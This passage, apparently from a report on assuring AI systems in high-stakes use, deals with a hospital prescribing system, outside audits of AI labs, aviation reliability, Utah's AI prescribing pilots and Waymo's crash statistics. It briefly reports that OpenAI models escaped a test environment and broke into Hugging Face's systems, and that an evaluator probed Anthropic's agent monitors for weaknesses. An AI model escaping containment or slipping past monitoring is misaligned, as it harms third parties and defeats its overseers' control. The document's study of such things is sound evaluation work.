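Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most reviewers had no more access to a model than any customer, and that they assessed systems only once even though companies kept changing them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

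Some reviewers had more access. When the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at level 1.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases of reviewers working inside the companies, both in 2026. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In the summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reviewers could not question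 the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The first case is good evidence for this kind of access, because an outsider found in three weeks what insiders had missed. The second shows that being on site is not enough. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started on those terms and would publish its risk assessments. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture had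 announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so anyone applying the Forum's conditions would want to know how the two companies keep that business separate from the evaluation.

OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

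Critics say this is much less access than an employee gets. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

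The Boeing case suggests that the critics are worried about the right things. The pilot's admission was in a message to a colleague, and the people who knew about the ten seconds were employees whom nobody outside thought to ask. An evaluator who could not read messages or speak freely to staff would probably have missed both. OpenAI did agree to let Apollo explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers can at least judge how far to trust a favourable report.

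Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators work at the companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They also say companies should give reasons whenever they refuse a request, and should be able to remove sensitive details from a report but not unwelcome findings. So far, nearly all of this depends on the companies' consent. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the auditor checks whether they have complied with that law.

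Even the fullest of these audits, like the safety cases for general-purpose models, would not show whether the hospital's prescribing system is safe. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only build products on someone else's model, though they say an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The board should therefore ask who has examined the model behind the prescribing system, and then arrange its own review of the product.

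That review can use the terms that evaluators are now negotiating. Several hospitals could share the cost of a reviewer who has no other business with the maker. The contract should let the reviewer read error reports from every hospital that uses the system, choose which of the maker's engineers to speak to, and publish a list of anything the maker withheld. If the maker refuses to show its error reports, the board should assume that the reports contain something the board would want to know, and should keep requiring doctors' signatures.

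## Starting under limits and revising the judgement in use

The pharmacist has checked 30,000 prescriptions without finding a serious error, but only about 300 of them were for blood thinners. By the zero-failure rule, 300 clean cases show only that the serious error rate for blood thinners is no more than about 1%, which is a hundred times the board's limit. The maker also plans to replace version 4.3 with version 4.4 in a few months. The board therefore has good evidence about most of this year's renewals, but much less about the most dangerous drugs or next year's software.

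The hospital could refuse the plan and keep the doctors signing everything. It would still learn, because the pharmacist could count the system's errors before a doctor corrects them. But supervised use can't show what happens without supervision, and the doctors would gain no time for other patients.

Alternatively, the board could openly accept a weaker claim, such as at most one seriously harmful error per 100 blood thinner prescriptions. The hospital issues about 1,000 of these a year, so the board would be accepting up to ten such errors annually. Most members would probably refuse to sign that once they saw it in writing.

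The remaining option is to start under limits, with the system prescribing alone for a few drugs and a few kinds of patient. The hospital would review the system's prescriptions and extend its use only as the record grew. Aviation, which engineers often hold up as a model, has long depended on learning from use, so it offers a precedent if the engineer objects that starting under limits means acting before the evidence is complete.

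### The aviation paradox

Regulators approve a new airliner partly on a prediction that each critical system will fail catastrophically about once in a billion hours, and no test can last long enough to establish that rate. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, adds that nobody can list every way in which a test differs from real flight. A test of one engine, for example, doesn't show how often a flock of birds will hit two. Even a small doubt about how well tests match real flight can undermine a claim of one failure in a billion hours, though it hardly matters to a claim that a part usually works.

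The predictions have nevertheless mostly come true. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for many years, which provides enough flying time to check the predictions. Downer cites an estimate that a traveller who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash.

Downer argues that regulators don't really work from tests and models, despite what the paperwork suggests. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, judge that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to perform about as well. This works because manufacturers have spent some seventy years refining one basic design. Fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands through a computer, and lightweight composite materials both promised large fuel savings, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades.

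The industry also investigates its accidents thoroughly. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators found that the corners of the rectangular windows had caused cracks in the metal, which pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such a fix stays useful only while new aircraft resemble earlier ones, and it takes a great many flights to find such faults.

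Concorde departed from the usual airliner design. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners and needed new wings, new alloys and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. Until July 2000 Concorde had an excellent reputation and no fatal crashes, but a clean record over that many flights could show only that the crash rate was below about one in 17,000 flights. That month, one crashed after take-off from Paris. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash isn't enough to establish the rate, but if the true rate had been one in a million flights, the chance of any crash in 50,000 flights would have been only about 5%.

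Nuclear reactors have the same problem on a larger scale. About 400 were operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the beginning of the nuclear age, their combined hours would have been only a tenth of those needed to demonstrate the required reliability. Reactors also differ a great deal, because engineers adapt even those of the same type to each site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts stressed that people could learn little about other plants from those designs. Downer replies that if accidents at different reactors don't count as evidence, neither do those reactors' years without accidents. The hospital can hold the maker to the same rule. If the maker dismisses an overdose elsewhere because it involved version 4.1, it can't also claim credit for version 4.1's months without incident.

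### Which pattern AI systems follow

An AI system can build up experience as fast as an airliner, because a hundred hospitals can run copies of the same prescribing program. But developers usually change an AI system far more often than manufacturers change an airliner. Unlike an engineer who alters a wing and knows which part is different, a developer who retrains a model can't tell in advance which prescriptions will change.

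*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, holds that any claim of trustworthiness covers one configuration, one set of tasks and one environment. An AI system that its maker retrains every few months is therefore in much the same position as the reactors, because each version has only a short record, even though the system as a whole may have a long one.

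A hospital buying an AI system can make its situation more like that of airliners by insisting on keeping each version for at least a year and asking the maker for a few small updates instead of one large one. It can also test each new version on old patient records, whereas past flights can't be repeated. Learning from accidents is harder to arrange, because an error at one hospital protects patients at another only if somebody reports it, finds the cause and publishes the findings.

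A small change can make even a stable design unsafe. The Boeing 737 had been in service for decades when Boeing added the MCAS software to the MAX, and the two crashes happened after Downer's paper was published. The 737's earlier record was still good evidence about the wings and doors, but not about software that could push the nose down.

### Positive trust balance

Developers of driverless cars can't wait for seventy years of refinement. Only large-scale driving can show that a car rarely kills anyone, but putting a large fleet on the road seems to require that evidence first. To get around this, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that a developer should first have good reason to expect the car to be safe enough, and then use evidence from its operation to become more certain.

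Koopman and Wagner distinguish the expected risk from the uncertainty around it. Suppose a developer's best estimate is that its car is half as dangerous as a human driver, but the evidence can't rule out that it is twice as dangerous. Traditional safety engineering would keep the car off the road until the evidence ruled that out. Koopman and Wagner would let it on the road, provided the developer does four things together.

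The developer must test and simulate as much as is practical. Koopman and Wagner describe a campaign of 10 billion simulated miles, built on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. Even so, an event that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of never appearing in the recordings. If there were 50 different events this rare, the recordings would probably miss about 18 of them. Cars in service would then encounter one of those 18 every five or six million miles.

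The developer must also follow established engineering practice, which can prevent known mistakes, such as training a model on the data later used to test its safety. Failing to follow it is a reason to doubt any other evidence that the car is safe, though following it doesn't show that the car is safe.

Feedback from operation is meant to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Koopman and Wagner want developers to investigate near misses, which are much more frequent than deaths, instead of waiting for a clear pattern of accidents, as companies usually do before a recall. They also want developers to track "safety performance indicators", each tied to a particular claim in the car's safety case. At the hospital, a near miss might be an overdose that the dose checker blocked or a prescription that a nurse queried. The claim that the system treats only eligible patients would need its own indicator,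 such as the number of prescriptions that relied on an out-of-date kidney test.

The last requirement is a safety culture, because feedback is useless to a company that ignores it. Koopman and Wagner warn developers not to start with a poor product on the excuse that later updates will fix it. Safety culture is also the requirement that outsiders can least easily check. Cruise collected plenty of data from its cars, but its first account to regulators omitted that one of them had dragged a pedestrian.

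The proposal also leaves open how much uncertainty is acceptable. Before the first car drives alone, someone has to decide how bad the worst plausible case may be, and a developer that wants to launch will be tempted to accept a lot of uncertainty. This gives the hospital a reason to set the limits itself rather than leave them to the maker.

### Utah's acne pilot

Nolla Health's acne pilot in Utah, which began on 5 October 2026, is an example of such limits. The system treats mild to moderate acne in adults, using only drugs applied to the skin. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each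 month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a human.

If the physicians find no harmful errors in the first 100 cases, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the harmful-error rate is no higher than about 3%. After 500 cases without a harmful error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600 and the limit to about 0.5%.

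These numbers may be enough for creams, because a poor choice usually causes dry or irritated skin, which the patient can see and report at the weekly check-in. But the reassurance comes much more from the short list of drugs than from the 500 patients. Doctors have used these drugs for decades, and the list limits the harm a bad choice could do.

The same 500 clean cases would be poor evidence for blood thinners. At a rate of 0.6%, the hospital's 1,000 prescriptions a year would include six serious errors. Harm from such drugs may also appear too late for the reviewer to see, because a patient can take a slightly wrong dose for months before having a stroke or a bleed. Sometimes the system can't get the information it needs. A commentator on Utah's renewal pilot points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the system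 can't (quoted in Drug Topics, 2026).

Utah's other pilots do require more evidence for riskier drugs. The Doctronic system may not renew controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that a physician must also check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Counting by class guards against a misleading average, but it is slow. The system completed fewer than 600 requests between January and September, so at most two classes could have reached 250. Even 250 renewals without an error would only lower the upper limit on the error rate for that class to 1.2%.

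Legion Health's pilot, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, has stricter targets. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If none of those 1,250 cases contained a harmful error, the upper limit on the rate of harmful errors would be about one in 400.

To move to its next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The agreement target is loose, because a system that physicians would correct one time in ten would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 cases. Neither this target nor Doctronic's 97% shows how serious the disagreements are. The absence of serious adverse events doesn't show that they were minor, because a patient can receive a bad prescription and come to no harm.

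Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That could be much stronger evidence than the 500 patients, but only if someone outside the company checked how many of the system's answers were right and how closely the cases resembled the people now using the app.

The sampling in the final stage is better at catching a sudden decline than a rare error. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is harmful, a physician who reads a tenth of them will find a harmful one about once every ten months, and ten will have gone out by then. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch some of the others, but not those whose effects patients never connect with the prescription.

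The pilot's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and covers only what the company proposed. All the parties must sign any amendment to that proposal. The contract forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm or to present the agreement as the state's endorsement. These terms will matter if the pilot goes well, because Nolla's adviser hopes to treat patients as young as 13 and the company is considering prescribing birth control. A good record with creams would be almost no evidence that the system could safely prescribe contraceptive pills, some of which can cause blood clots.

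### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, whose driverless taxis operate in several American cities, is much further along. By the end of June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. Its published percentages work out as follows:

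| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

The claim about injuries is strong. Waymo raised the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, human drivers would have had about 700 injury crashes, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% lower. Waymo had only 3 serious crashes, but human drivers would have had 58, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. At 95% confidence, the upper limit for Waymo's serious crash rate is less than a seventh of the human rate.

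The figures come from Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the work. Companies must report such crashes to the federal road safety agency, and Waymo publishes the list of reports it used. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, also found a large difference. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

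Waymo does not list deaths separately, so these figures do not show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would have led to about three deaths over this distance. Of Waymo's three worst crashes, none, some or all may have been fatal. Even with no deaths, the distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95% confidence that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers.

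However, at least one crash involving a Waymo has been fatal. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. If that crash counts, as it should in a comparison that ignores fault, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles in total with no further deaths. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million in March, so the fleet has been adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter and could reach 435 million in the spring of 2027. Excluding the crash because the Waymo was stopped would require excluding the same kind of crash from the human figures.

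The national death rate is also a rough standard, since it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo's own comparison leaves out motorways, and Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The record therefore can't show how the cars would perform on motorways or in heavy snow, which is rare in the five cities (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta).

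Results for a single city can look better than they are. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Over that distance, human drivers would have about two serious crashes on average, and none about 15% of the time.

Waymo has also changed its software over the years, so the total combines many versions. It is good evidence that the company's way of developing and releasing cars has produced safe ones, which is roughly how regulators judge a new airliner, but it is weaker evidence that the next update will be safe.

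### Who carries the risk of learning

When a company learns how safe its system is from use, the first patients and pedestrians bear the risk, while the company and later users gain most of the benefit. Waymo's record is reassuring today, but nobody could have known in advance that it would be. At the human rate for serious crashes, its cars had to drive about 14 million miles without one before the record could show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. Until then, everyone who shared the streets with them was part of the test, including pedestrians, who had not been asked to take part.

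Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, argue that moving risk from some people to others needs an explicit justification, even when the total risk falls. They imagine a car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid hitting someone. Such a car would reduce total harm but still treat small people unfairly.

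Those who favour starting early reply that waiting also harms people. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made this case for driverless cars in 2017, estimating how many lives could be lost by waiting until the cars are nearly perfect. Koopman and Wagner observe that such calculations assume the developer knows how safe the car is on the day it launches. If the developer doesn't know, launching early might lead to more deaths rather than fewer. Menon and Alexander note that in medicine the alternative to a machine may be no care at all. The director of Utah's AI office likewise told KSL that the state has too few health workers and long waits.

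The Utah Medical Licensing Board was not persuaded by this kind of reasoning. It argued that every renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, and that without reassessment people may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state answered that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. If the physician really checks, that is a fair answer for the first phase, when patients face about the same risk as before. It doesn't cover the later phases, in which the system prescribes before any physician review. For those phases, the state pointed to its monthly reports and its power to cancel the pilot if the system misses "safety benchmarks", but it gave no figures for these in its letter.

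The case for starting early is strongest when the person taking the risk understands it, could benefit and can refuse. An adult who tries an acne app can meet all three conditions, but her consent means less if she chooses a $4.99-a-month app because she can't afford a dermatologist. Pedestrians can't refuse, so a city that allows driverless cars owes them tighter limits at the start and a public account of the results.

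Menon and Alexander accept that a long-term gain can sometimes justify a higher short-term risk, but only to refine other ways of balancing risks, and with the reasons set out in the safety case. The hospital therefore can't justify harming this year's patients by pointing to what it will know in five years. It needs good grounds to expect that the first patients will be at least as safe as they are now. Some uncertainty will remain, and the hospital can limit how many people it could hurt by starting with few patients. Any patient who prefers a doctor should get one without waiting longer than before.

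### Rules to set before the start

The board should write its rules before the system issues its first unsupervised prescription, because the maker will want to keep its contract and doctors will want to keep the time they save, so both will explain away bad results. The board could begin by allowing the system 2,000 renewals a month for low-risk drugs, while doctors continue to sign prescriptions for blood thinners. One full-time pharmacist, spending five minutes on each renewal, could review all 2,000 soon after the system issued them.

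Besides serious errors, she should count the overdoses that the checker blocks, the prescriptions that nurses query and the patients who return with side effects, because these will show a change sooner than deaths will. She should also check the facts that the assurance case depends on, such as the dates of kidney tests and the version actually running. Someone else should keep planting errors, since a reviewer who finds nothing for months may stop looking carefully. To catch the slow harm that the Licensing Board described, the hospital could have a doctor examine a random group of patients after six months.

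Some changes make old evidence useless, while others affect only part of it:

| Change | What happens to the earlier evidence |
|---|---|
| The maker retrains the model, or its supplier replaces the model underneath | The measured error rate no longer counts; doctors sign again until the new version passes the old cases and a fresh sample |
| The hospital adds a drug or a new group of patients | The evidence stands for existing cases; the new ones start with a doctor's signature |
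| Technicians change the records software, or the laboratory changes its units | The pharmacist tests again whether the system recognises who is eligible |
| Someone edits the table of maximum doses | Engineers test the dose checker again; the other evidence stands |
| The wards stop examining patients every year | The board reconsiders whether removing the doctors' signatures is safe |

The hospital can't repeat its 15-month test for every version, and Koopman and Wagner expect that developers of driverless cars couldn't afford to repeat their road tests for every update. The hospital therefore has good reason to accept new versions rarely and to ask what each would improve.

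A single serious error should put doctors back in charge of that drug until someone finds the cause. Three in the first 10,000 prescriptions should end unsupervised use altogether. A system at the board's limit would reach three about 8% of the time, and one with five times the permitted rate about 88%. If the pharmacist reviews everything, she will see the third error soon after it happens. If she reviewed only a tenth, about 30 serious errors would probably have gone out before she found three, so the hospital should not move to sampling until the system has a long clean record.

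The hospital also needs a plan for stopping the system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that halting a robot can be dangerous if it is balancing or carrying a load, and that human intervention achieves little when people lack the information, time or authority to act. A patient whose epilepsy medicine runs out because the hospital has switched off the system is also in danger. The pharmacist should be able to stop the system without asking the maker or waiting for the board to meet. The hospital also needs enough doctors on call to sign the prescriptions the system would have handled, starting with those for patients who have only a few days' medicine left.
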